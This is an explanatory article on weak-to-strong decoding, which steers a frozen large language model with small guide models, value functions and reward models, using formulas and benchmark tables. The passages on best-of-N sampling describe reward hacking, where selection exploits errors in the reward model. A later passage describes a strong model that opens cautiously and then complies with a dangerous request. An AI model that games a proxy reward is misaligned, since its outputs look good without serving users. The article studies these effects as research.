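# Weak-to-Strong Decoding: Steering a Strong Language Model with Weaker Models and Value Functions

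## How a frozen language model can be steered while it writes

Weak-to-strong decoding is a family of methods for changing what a large language model writes while the model stays frozen, meaning that its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change. As the large model, called the strong model, produces a response, a smaller component called the guide makes some continuations more likely and others less likely. The guide can be a small language model or a learned function that estimates how well an unfinished answer will turn out. Developers usually get a model to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests by training it further, which is slow and expensive for the largest models. Weak-to-strong decoding is meant to achieve some of the same effect with a guide small enough to train cheaply.

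### Next-token distributions and sampling

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt together with the part of the response written so far is the prefix. For each prefix the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and this list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. A model seen as a rule that turns prefixes into such distributions is a policy; π_S stands for the policy of the strong model. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is then a product of single steps, as Lambert (2025) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models from human judgments:

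π_S(y | x) = π_S(y₁ | x) × π_S(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π_S(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Decoding is the step that chooses a token from the distribution, and *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways to do it. Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.5, "No" 0.3 and "The" 0.2. Greedy decoding always picks "Sure", while plain sampling picks it half the time. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities, so with k = 2, "Sure" gets 0.625 and "No" gets 0.375. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A temperature setting sharpens or flattens the whole distribution before sampling.

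A program can steer a language model without changing its weights by altering the next-token probabilities before a token is sampled, or by rejecting a sampled token. Each chosen token becomes part of the text the model continues from, so changing one early word can change everything after it.

### Base models and aligned models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token on a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert gives two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

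That further training has three standard steps. Developers train the language model on questions with good answers, train a second model to capture human preferences, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model against the second one. The result is called an aligned model. "Aligned" has a narrow meaning here. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses it mainly for the ability to follow instructions and sets aside the broader sense of conforming to human values.

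Base and aligned models of the same size agree on most tokens. Fei and colleagues found that the disagreements are concentrated at a small share of positions, and many involve style, such as the opening words of an answer. This is the main reason to expect that a small guide could steer a larger model, since it would need to be right only at those positions. However, Lambert rejects the view that alignment teaches only style, because base models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. When the Allen Institute for AI revised only the later training of a small model, OLMoE Instruct, its average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48. A small guide can plausibly supply a polite opening or a refusal, but it is less clear whether it can supply a skill it lacks.

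### Preference data and reward models

Most guides learn what counts as a good answer from preference data. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, sometimes on a five- or eight-point scale that developers later reduce to a binary choice. The method became common because comparing two answers is much easier than writing a good one. The label records only which answer the annotator preferred. Lambert points out that this answer need not be correct, and that both may be wrong.

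A reward model turns these comparisons into scores. Developers take a language model and add a small output layer that produces one number, the reward r(x, y), for a prompt and a finished response. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

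P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability for the answer the annotator chose. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the zero point of a reward is arbitrary, and a cut-off such as "reward above 2" is meaningful only for the reward model that produced the score.

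The score is also a proxy for what people want. Annotators tend to favor long answers, familiar formatting and agreement with their own views, and a reward model learns these preferences too. Systems that optimize strongly for reward therefore usually limit the optimization, most commonly with a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the original. It is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and a small value suggests that the model has kept its original abilities.

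### Why a small model is cheaper to tune

The computation needed to train on one token grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so tuning a model with 7 billion weights takes about a tenth as much computation as tuning one with 70 billion on the same data, and far less memory. Fei and colleagues cite 11,776 hours on H100 chips for the reinforcement-learning stage of Tülu 3 405B alone. Lambert reproduces the figures for Olmo 3 Think, a model with 32 billion weights. The first stage tried four settings on 256 chips each for 36 hours, or about 37,000 chip-hours, and a later extension of the reinforcement learning ran on 224 chips for 21 days, or about 113,000 chip-hours. Developing the recipe can take ten to a hundred times as much computation as the last few runs, so teams do much of that work on small models.

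Developers normally repeat the tuning for every size of model in a family. A guide can in principle serve several strong models, and Fei and colleagues used guides 7 to 14 times smaller than the models they steered. This saves tuning but adds computation, because the guide has to run whenever the strong model does. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also warns that learning a value function from scratch to use as a guide can be as difficult as tuning the large model.

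### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to steer a frozen model with a reward model. The system draws N complete responses to the same prompt, scores each and returns the one with the highest reward. This changes the distribution of answers that users see without changing the model.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, illustrate this with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-N returns the bad output only if all N draws are bad, so it returns the good one with probability 1 − 1/2^N, which is about 94% at N = 4. They also prove two limits that hold for any model. The win rate, meaning the share of comparisons in which the selected response earns a higher reward than a single fresh draw, is at most N/(N + 1), because the fresh draw has a one in N + 1 chance of being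 the best of N + 1 independent draws. The KL divergence from the original model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N.

| Responses drawn (N) | Highest possible win rate | Upper bound on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |

Researchers had often treated the second formula as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it can be far too high. In the two-output example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large N becomes. Best-of-N therefore raises reward considerably while departing only modestly from the original model, and most of the gain comes from the first few draws.

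These win rates are based on the reward model's scores. As N grows, best-of-N becomes more likely to select responses that score well because of errors in the reward model, a failure known as reward hacking. Earlier theoretical work concluded from this that best-of-N was suboptimal. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute that conclusion for win rate, the measure most evaluations use. They prove that best-of-N achieves the optimal win rate under true preferences if the reward model ranks typical pairs of responses correctly and N is well tuned. In their analysis, reward hacking still occurs at large N, and removing it requires a modified selection rule.

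A more basic limit of best-of-N is that the reward model scores only finished responses, so the system must write all N to the end before discarding any, even those that went wrong in the first sentence. Best-of-N can also choose only among answers the strong model happens to produce. If one response in a hundred is acceptable, 16 draws have about a 15% chance of including an acceptable one, and reaching a 95% chance takes roughly 300 draws.

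Scoring responses before they are finished saves much of this effort. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) describes a version that starts many responses, scores them partway and stops writing the weakest. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, choose block by block. The strong model proposes several short continuations, a scorer picks one, and the model continues from there. They matched the reward of best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar gain on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, where four candidates per block of 16 tokens beat 16 complete responses. If the block is as long as the answer, the method is the same as best-of-N. These methods need to score unfinished text, which a reward model trained on finished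 responses does not do reliably. Mudgal and colleagues therefore train a value function to estimate the reward that the finished response will earn.

### Two meanings of "weak-to-strong"

The phrase became widely known through a different line of work. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, asked how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They first tuned a small model on correct labels and collected its predictions on new examples, errors included. They then tuned a strong model on those predictions. For comparison they tuned another copy of the strong model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

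(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the strong model trained on weak labels reaches 70%, the strong model has recovered half of the gap. GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% of the gap when training included a term that rewarded confident predictions. Results were much worse for training reward models. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), attributes the main limits to the quality of the weak model and the training objective.

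Weak-to-strong decoding leaves the strong model's weights unchanged. A weak guide steers the response while it is being written, and the effect ends when the guide is switched off. Zhou and colleagues describe their decoding method as an instance of weak-to-strong generalization, and both approaches aim to use a weak source to bring out what a strong model already knows. A strong model trained on many weak labels may learn the pattern behind them and ignore scattered mistakes. Decoding doesn't average over examples in this way, so a guide's mistake at one token can go straight into the text.

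### Speculative decoding is a different technique

Small models also assist large ones in speculative decoding, but only to save time. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022), a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one parallel pass. If the draft model gave a token a probability q no higher than the large model's probability p, the system keeps the token. Otherwise it keeps the token with probability p/q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gave a higher probability than the draft model did, in proportion to the difference.

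This rule reproduces the large model's distribution exactly. Suppose the large model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, while the draft model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The draft model proposes "yes" 80% of the time, and the system keeps 62.5% of those proposals, so the output is "yes" 50% of the time. The system keeps every proposed "no" (20% of cases) and replaces every rejected "yes" (30% of cases) with "no", so the output is "no" the other 50% of the time. Leviathan and colleagues used this method to make an 11-billion-weight model two to three times faster, and *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking the outputs of language-model services, describes speedups in that range as common.

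Replacing the small model with a bad one would slow speculative decoding without changing its output distribution. The same swap would make guided decoding produce worse text, because guided decoding uses the small model to change the output distribution.

### Three forms of guidance

Guides act on the strong model, π_S, in three main ways. First, a value function V can score candidate tokens. The system then multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV), where λ sets the strength of the guidance, and rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. Mudgal and colleagues use both this form and the blockwise one. Second, the system can compare the probabilities from two copies of a small model, one tuned (π_W) and one untuned (π_W0), to find what tuning changed. It can apply that shift to π_S or, as Zhou and colleagues do, use it to rank partial responses. Third, the weak model can write some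 of the tokens itself and leave the strong model to continue from them, as Fei and colleagues do.

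## What a value function says about an unfinished answer

Multiplying a token's probability by exp(λV) requires a number V for unfinished text. The standard definition of V comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent should act to earn rewards, and treats writing as a series of decisions.

### Writing as a series of decisions

In a decision process, an agent in some state takes an action, moves to a new state and may receive a reward. When a language model writes, the state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the new state is the prefix with that token added. The reward is zero until the response is complete, then r(x, y) for the whole response. This final reward can come from a reward model, or it can be 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one. Mudgal and colleagues give another example, the logarithm of the probability that a response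 is safe.

The value of a prefix s is the average reward of the responses that a stated policy π would write from it:

V^π(s) = E[ r(x, y) | the response begins with s and π writes the rest ]

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the model will complete it correctly. If a model reaches the right answer in 6 of 20 attempts from a half-written solution, the value of that solution is about 0.3. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey of methods that use extra computation while a model answers, identifies this average reward as the best possible score for a prefix (an unfinished answer) when the system will commit to one prefix and return one completion of it. A system that wrote several completions and kept the best would have reason to score a risky prefix above its average.

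Under a fixed policy, the value of a prefix is the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Suppose the next token is "Sure" with probability 0.5, "No" with 0.3 or "The" with 0.2, and the resulting prefixes have values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. The value before the choice is 0.47. If the model then writes "No", the value rises to 0.9.

Reinforcement learning usually separates the value of a state from the value of an action, called a Q-value, because the same action can have several outcomes. A robot may slip, and a card player doesn't know which card comes next. Adding a token to a prefix has exactly one outcome and earns nothing by itself, so the value of choosing token a is simply the value of the prefix it creates:

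Q(s, a) = V(s + a)

A function that scores prefixes can therefore also score a candidate token, by scoring the prefix with that token appended. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (2024) argues that such a function is easier to learn than one that must return a separate number for every token in the vocabulary. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs on mathematics problems and found a small advantage for scoring prefixes, with 82.3% against 81.4% correct on one set and 67.4% against 66.4% on a harder one. However, scoring prefixes requires a separate evaluation for each candidate. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the number of evaluations by scoring only the k most likely tokens under the original model.

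### Why the probabilities are multiplied by exp(λV)

The usual goal is to find the policy π that maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from π_S:

E_π[ r(x, y) ] − (1/λ) × KL(π ‖ π_S)

A large λ means a small penalty for departing from the original model. Papers use different letters for this trade-off, and some use the reciprocal, so a "strength" of 0.1 in one paper can correspond to λ = 10 in another.

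The best policy for this goal has an exact formula. For whole responses it is

π*(y | x) = π_S(y | x) × exp(λ r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_S(y | x) × exp(λ r(x, y)) over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = (1/λ) log[ π*(y | x) / π_S(y | x) ] + (1/λ) log Z(x)

Substituting this into the goal makes the π_S terms cancel, which leaves

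(1/λ) log Z(x) − (1/λ) × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π = π* gives the maximum.

A program cannot use this formula directly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens, and Z(x) is a sum over all of them. However, the formula can be broken into single tokens. The probability that π* chooses token a after prefix s comes from adding up all the responses that begin with s + a, which gives

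π*(a | s) ∝ π_S(a | s) × E[ exp(λ r) | s + a ]

where the average is over completions written by π_S, and ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1". This becomes the reweighting rule once we define the soft value of a prefix as

V_soft(s) = (1/λ) log E[ exp(λ r) | s ]

so that π*(a | s) ∝ π_S(a | s) × exp(λ V_soft(s + a)). The rescaling now runs over one vocabulary, and sampling token by token from this rule produces exactly the same responses, with the same probabilities, as sampling whole responses from π*. Zhou, Wang and colleagues present this as a known result and credit several earlier papers. It relies on the fact that adding a token has only one outcome.

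Only differences between the candidates' values affect the rule. In *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) subtract the current prefix's value from every candidate's value, which doesn't change the probabilities after rescaling. The equations can also be used to derive values from probabilities. *From r to Q∗* (2024) shows that any language model is the optimal policy for some reward, which is why a pair of small models can supply values through their token probabilities.

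### Expected value and soft value

Many systems put the expected reward under π_S in the exponent instead of the soft value. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting rule, π_S × exp(λV), is optimal for choosing one token, with a penalty on that token's KL divergence, if π_S writes the rest without guidance. In practice the guidance continues, and the soft value takes this into account.

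For example, suppose λ = 4 and the strong model gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each. The response earns 1 or 0 with equal chance after A, and always earns 0.5 after B. Both tokens have an expected value of 0.5, so guidance by expected value leaves their probabilities unchanged. The soft value of A is (1/4) log[(e⁴ + 1)/2], or about 0.83, while that of B is 0.5. Raising e to λ times these values gives weights of 27.8 and 7.4, so A's probability under the exact optimum is about 0.79.

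A is better because the system can still influence what happens after it. After A, the optimal policy picks the rewarding continuation 98% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.98. The goal subtracts a quarter of the KL divergence, which is 0.60, leaving 0.98 − 0.15 = 0.83. Over the whole example, the optimal policy gets an average reward of 0.88. A system that used expected values at every step would get 0.74, because it would choose A only half the time.

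The gap between the two values depends on how strongly the system steers:

| λ | Expected value of A | Soft value of A | Optimal probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

When guidance is weak (small λ), the soft value is roughly the expected reward plus λ/2 times the variance of the reward. As λ grows, it approaches the reward of the best response that could still follow. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) defines value as this limit, so it scores each prefix by its best possible completion. This is reasonable if the system can reliably find that completion. But a model can usually recover from a bad prefix by correcting itself, so the best completion of a bad prefix may be nearly as good as that of a good one.

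Expected values can also rank tokens in the wrong order. Zhou, Wang and colleagues construct a case in which one branch always earns 0.1, while the other earns 1 with a probability of 5% and otherwise 0, so the expected values are 0.1 and 0.05. As λ increases, guidance by expected value converges to the branch worth 0.1, while the exact optimum converges to the response worth 1 in the other branch. When every reward is either 1 or 0, both rules rank tokens in the same order because the soft value rises with the probability of success, but they still assign different probabilities.

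There is still a good argument for using the simpler quantity. Under π_S, the average value of the next prefix equals the value of the current one, and shifting probability toward higher values can only raise that average. A system that does this at every token therefore earns at least as much reward, on average, as the unguided model. Einbinder and colleagues add that if the average value of the next prefix is at least c at every step, the expected reward of the finished responses is also at least c. Both results require V to be the true expected reward under π_S.

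Zhou, Wang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of guidance in practice, using a guide with 1 billion weights. On grade-school arithmetic problems, Llama 3 8B went from 69.1% correct to 77.8% with expected values and 78.4% with soft values. On competition problems, it went from 25.4% to 24.9% with expected values and 27.1% with soft values. Soft values were only slightly more accurate than expected values, but had less than half the KL divergence in both cases. Some of the advantage may come from training, since Q♯ also gathers new data as the guide improves and learns the distribution of rewards instead of only the average.

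The soft value describes what an optimal policy could achieve, but its formula uses only responses written by π_S. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless calls the optimal policy's value inaccessible in practice, because nobody can sample from that policy in advance. The disagreement is partly about definitions. The paper defines value as the expected reward under the optimal policy and leaves out the cost of later steering. In the example above, this would give A a value of 0.98 instead of 0.83 and make the system choose it too often. But the paper is right that samples from π_S can give a poor estimate. If one completion in a thousand succeeds and λ = 10, the soft value is 0.31, but a developer who draws 100 completions has a 90% chance of seeing no success and estimating the value as zero.

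### A reward model's score on a fragment

The value V of an unfinished response is a forecast of how the answer will turn out. A reward model trained on finished responses instead scores a text as if it ended there, so it can give a low score to a careful explanation that stops in mid-sentence. ARGS, an early method of guided decoding, uses the reward model's score as V at every token.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on comparisons of finished responses can give fragments any score, because those scores don't affect the training loss. In their extreme example, the reward model gives every fragment zero and awards the full score only at the last token. It fits the preference data perfectly, but a system guided by it would follow π_S exactly until the final token.

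The theorem describes what training allows, and real networks may behave better. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) scored partial responses to 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that the correlation between partial and final scores rose steadily as the responses grew longer. It concludes that partial scores predict final ones well, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. A fragment containing most of an answer will naturally score like the whole, and the correlation was lowest near the beginning, where steering has the most influence. A guide also has to rank different continuations of the same prompt, and a correlation across many prompts can be high simply because some prompts are easier than others.

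Hu and colleagues tested the two kinds of score as guides, steering small base models at every token. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions, and a separate reward model graded the results. For Qwen3-1.7B the grades were as follows:

| Guide | Harmful requests | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6.47 | 1.81 |
| Reward model's score on the fragment | −3.51 | −9.57 |
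| Trained value function | 16.25 | 5.53 |

Scores on fragments slightly improved responses to harmful requests but made responses to ordinary instructions considerably worse, while the trained values improved both. The trained values had the same advantage with Llama-3.2-1B. The comparison somewhat favors the value function because it learned from a reward model with 8 billion parameters, while the fragment scores came from a smaller model in the same family.

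Training can make a reward model's scores on fragments behave like values. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives an example with the question "What is the capital of Italy?" As the response "It is Rome" appears, the score falls over the opening words, then rises sharply at "Rome". If the response continues as "Rome, GA", the score falls again.

Rashid and colleagues instead train on pairs of fragments, giving each fragment the label of the response it came from. With unlimited data, the scores reflect how often a response that began with one fragment beat a response that began with the other. This forecast assumes that the fragment will be continued as the people or models who wrote the dataset would have continued it, and the strong model may continue it differently.

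### A value belongs to the policy that finishes the answer

Using a weak model as a guide is difficult mainly because the value of an unfinished answer depends on the ability of the model that will finish it. A half-written proof that one model would probably complete correctly may be hopeless for another. A reward, by contrast, depends only on the finished text, so any competent judge can assess it.

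Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, asked GPT-5 to estimate how likely a much weaker model, Qwen3-8B-Base, was to complete partial solutions to mathematics problems correctly. They measured the actual success rates by having Qwen finish each solution several times. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164, which means it was typically off by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error fell to 0.129 when the prompt also gave Qwen's size and average success rate and told GPT-5 to infer Qwen's ability from the text. A model with 8 billion weights that they trained on the actual outcomes had an error of 0.051. Newer models may understand the mathematics better than GPT-5 did, but they would still have to guess what another model can do.

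*V₀* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the value model an explicit description of the policy, in the form of a list of earlier prompts and whether the policy solved each one. The value model then predicts whether that policy will solve a new prompt. For three policies, it ranked a solved prompt above an unsolved one about 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An ordinary reward model did so between 54% and 69% of the time. V₀ makes its prediction before the policy generates its first token, so it can help decide which model should answer a question but cannot steer the answer.

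An example shows the effect of using values from the wrong policy. Suppose a response can take a hard route, which earns 1 if the model completes it and 0 if it fails, or an easy route, which always earns 0.5. The weak model completes the hard route 10% of the time and the strong model 90%. The strong model initially chooses each route with probability 0.5, and λ = 4.

| Source of the values | Value of hard route | Value of easy route | Probability of hard route | Average reward |
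|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Weak model's completions | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Strong model's completions | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The last column shows the results when the strong model finishes the response. Correct values raise its average reward from 0.70 without guidance to 0.83. The weak model's values lower it to 0.57, even though they are perfectly accurate for the weak model. Expected-value guidance loses its guarantee here because V no longer describes π_S. Stronger guidance lowers the reward further, and at λ = 10 the hard route's probability falls to 2%. Soft values reduce the error but don't eliminate it. They give the hard route a probability of 0.46 when computed from the weak model's completions, compared with 0.87 when computed from the strong model's.

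The small model's value estimates can also err in the opposite direction, making an opening look safer than it is. For example, a small model with safety training may nearly always follow a cautious opening with a harmless answer, while an untuned strong model may write the same opening and then comply with a dangerous request.

Some mismatch between the weak model's values and the strong model's is tolerable. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that a system that keeps only the highest-scoring candidates needs scores in the right order, but not on the right scale. If the strong model were better at everything but the same prefixes were still the most promising, weak-model values would still select the right ones. Multiplying by exp(λV) is more demanding because the size of each difference in value determines how far the probabilities move. When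 the order itself changes, as with the hard and easy routes, both methods go wrong.

### Tone, refusals and hard reasoning

The order is least likely to change when the text already written largely settles the outcome. After a warm first sentence in a film review, almost any fluent model will continue warmly. After "I can't help with that", most models will go on to explain the refusal. In such cases, a weak model's completions are a reasonable substitute for the strong model's.

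Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that guides built on the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, could steer versions with up to 1.5 billion weights toward positive film reviews and better summaries of Reddit posts. However, these models all belong to one family and learned from similar text, so their continuations are more alike than those of two unrelated models would be.

Hard reasoning is the opposite case, because the outcome depends on steps that only some models can carry out. Process reward models score each step of a solution, and many systems treat these scores as estimates of the chance of success. Park and colleagues found that the scores tended to overestimate that chance, especially when a weaker model had to finish the solution or the problems were harder than those in the training data. They find this unsurprising, since a process reward model receives the problem and the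 steps but no information about which model will continue.

Reasoning values are also hard to compute, even for the right policy. Judging whether half a solution will succeed can require much of the work of solving the problem. Shan and colleagues trained value models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights that estimate value in a single pass, and the larger ones were barely more accurate. Such a model picked the best of eight possible next steps 20% of the time, where chance would give 12.5%. A model that wrote out its reasoning before estimating was right 33% of the time, but doing this at every token would take a lot of compute.

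Steering complicates this further because it changes the policy that the values describe. Liu, Li and colleagues note that a guide trained only on the original model's responses learns little about the better responses it should steer the model toward. As its steering becomes more successful, it more often has to score prefixes unlike those it was trained on.

The guide can be much smaller than the strong model, because what matters is whose completions it learned from. Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained a guide with 1 billion weights on completions by models with 70 billion, so that it estimated the strong model's values rather than its own. On competition mathematics, it raised Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6% to 63.1% correct and Llama 3 70B from 45.6% to 46.4%. A guide with 3 billion weights raised them to 64.1% and 46.7%. These gains are modest, but they are similar in size to those the same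 method achieved on 8-billion-weight models, so on these problems the guidance still helped when the strong model was much larger than the guide.

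## Small value models trained to score a stronger model's tokens

A value model is usually a small language model with an extra output layer that reads a prefix and predicts the reward of the finished response as a single number. To train one, developers have the strong model answer many prompts, score the finished answers with a reward model, and fit the small model to predict those scores from the unfinished text. They need the strong model's text and, for some decoding methods, its token probabilities, but not its weights.

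### From attribute classifiers to value functions

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, set out to make a language model write text with a chosen attribute, such as formality, without retraining it. Bayes' rule gives the next-token probabilities when the finished text must have the attribute:

P(token | prefix, attribute) ∝ P(token | prefix) × P(attribute | prefix + token)

The language model supplies the first factor and a small classifier supplies the second. Yang and Klein trained the classifier to predict whether the finished text would have the attribute, using every prefix of each labeled text and giving each prefix the full text's label. Their rule is a special case of multiplying by exp(λV). If the reward is the log probability that a finished response has the attribute, and λ = 1, then exp(λ × soft value) is exactly P(attribute | prefix).

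One test was to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. Given the first line, the model had to write a second line that rhymed, kept the meter and ended a sentence. On 154 first lines, GPT-2 Medium never succeeded, a fine-tuned copy succeeded on 21%, and GPT-2 guided by small classifiers succeeded on 44%. The automatic checker was strict and passed only 45% of Shakespeare's own second lines. In one case, the line had to end at the tenth syllable with a rhyme for "fear". "Clear" would have fit after seven syllables, but the guided model wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable.

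Mudgal and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no attribute with a numerical reward. They proved that training the value model to predict the final reward from every prefix leads toward the true value function, provided the strong model wrote the training responses. They also proposed CD-Q, which trains the value model's prediction for a prefix to match the average of its own predictions for the possible next prefixes, weighted by π_S. CD-Q uses the actual reward only for complete responses, and training gradually spreads this information back to earlier prefixes. It can learn from text that other models wrote, but it needs the strong model's probabilities during training. When the reward was the length of the response, CD-Q's predictions were much less noisy than those of a model trained on final rewards.

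*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* uses temporal-difference learning, a standard method that blends these two targets. GPT-4 preferred the resulting summaries to FUDGE's about 60% of the time, and found them about as good as the best of 128 complete samples. To test whether more accurate values improve the text, the paper estimated the true value of each partial answer as the average reward of ten completions. When the training set grew from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, the value model's mean squared error against these estimates fell from 0.85 to 0.68, and the average reward of the guided responses rose from 0.29 to 0.41.

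Developers who tune a model with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, already have a value model. PPO trains it alongside the policy to judge whether each response turned out better than expected, and developers usually discard it afterwards. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept it and used it for Monte Carlo tree search. Before writing each token, the program explores a tree of possible continuations many times. Each time, it follows promising tokens to a prefix it has not yet tried, gets a value for that prefix and passes the value back up the tree. After these searches, it favors the token it visited most. This raised the success rate at writing positive continuations of negative prompts by 34 percentage points over ordinary sampling from the same tuned model. However, the value model describes the policy that PPO produced, so one trained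 with a small model could mislead a larger one.

### What the standard loss gets wrong

FUDGE's training method, with a numerical reward in place of a label, is the standard way to train a value model. For a response of T tokens it minimizes

L_standard = (1/T) × Σₜ [ V(x, y₁…yₜ) − r(x, y) ]²

Every prefix of a response has the same target, the reward for the full response. If an answer explains a chemical reaction clearly but adds a dangerous instruction in its last sentence, the target is low even for the harmless opening. With unlimited data this would not be a problem, because the same opening would also appear in many good answers. The prediction with the smallest squared error would be the average reward of all answers that begin this way, which is the value.

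Real datasets have only a few responses to each prompt, and hardly any two share a prefix beyond the first few tokens. The data therefore contain no evidence that the value changed between, say, token 50 and token 51. A network can fit such data by recognizing the response early and predicting the same value until the end. Hu and colleagues found this pattern in models trained with the standard loss, whose predicted values changed during the first few tokens and then became almost constant. Such a model is poor at steering the stronger model, because only differences between the candidates' values change the token probabilities.

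Their training data probably made the problem worse. They used about 117,000 responses from two existing datasets, and 17 language models wrote the responses in one of them. The theorem of Mudgal and colleagues assumes that π_S wrote the text, so it does not apply here. Even with unlimited data, a value model trained with the standard loss would learn to predict how well the dataset's mixture of authors tends to finish an answer.

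### Matching only the average

Hu and colleagues' repair is to compare the reward with the average of the token values:

L_aggregate = [ (1/T) × Σₜ V(x, y₁…yₜ) − r(x, y) ]²

The model may now give a high value to one prefix and a low value to the next, as long as the average over the response is right. To test whether these differences meant anything, the researchers inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple." into 200 responses and measured how far the values of the inserted tokens fell below those of the other tokens. The results below are for Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary conversations, in standard deviations:

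| Position of the phrase | Standard loss | Aggregate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| One quarter in | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Halfway | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| Three quarters in | 1.7 | 4.8 |

The model trained with the standard loss reacted strongly only at the start. The aggregate loss also did better on subtler damage, such as a repeated sentence, where the drop was 1.8, compared with 0.7 for the standard loss.

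Hu and colleagues conclude that the aggregate loss gives more faithful value estimates. That is true if "faithful" means locating bad tokens, but the loss does not in general recover the expected reward. For example, a response might have two tokens, where the first is always the same and the second makes the reward 1 or 0 with equal probability. The true value is 0.5 after the first token and 1 or 0 after the second. These values average 0.75 when the reward is 1 and 0.25 when it is 0, so the true value function has a positive aggregate loss. Values of 0.5 followed by 1.5 or −0.5 give zero loss, as do values of 0 followed by 2 or 0, so the loss does not distinguish between these two solutions.

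Both solutions still give the better token the higher value, so they steer in the right direction. But the gap between the two tokens' values is 2 instead of 1, so the same λ steers twice as hard. Some of the measured advantage over the standard loss may come from this stronger steering, and a comparison at equal KL divergence would separate its effect from any other advantage. The exaggerated gap matters more in value filtering, which rejects tokens whose expected reward is below a cut-off, because the values are no longer expected rewards.

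### The comparison with ARGS and Transfer Q∗

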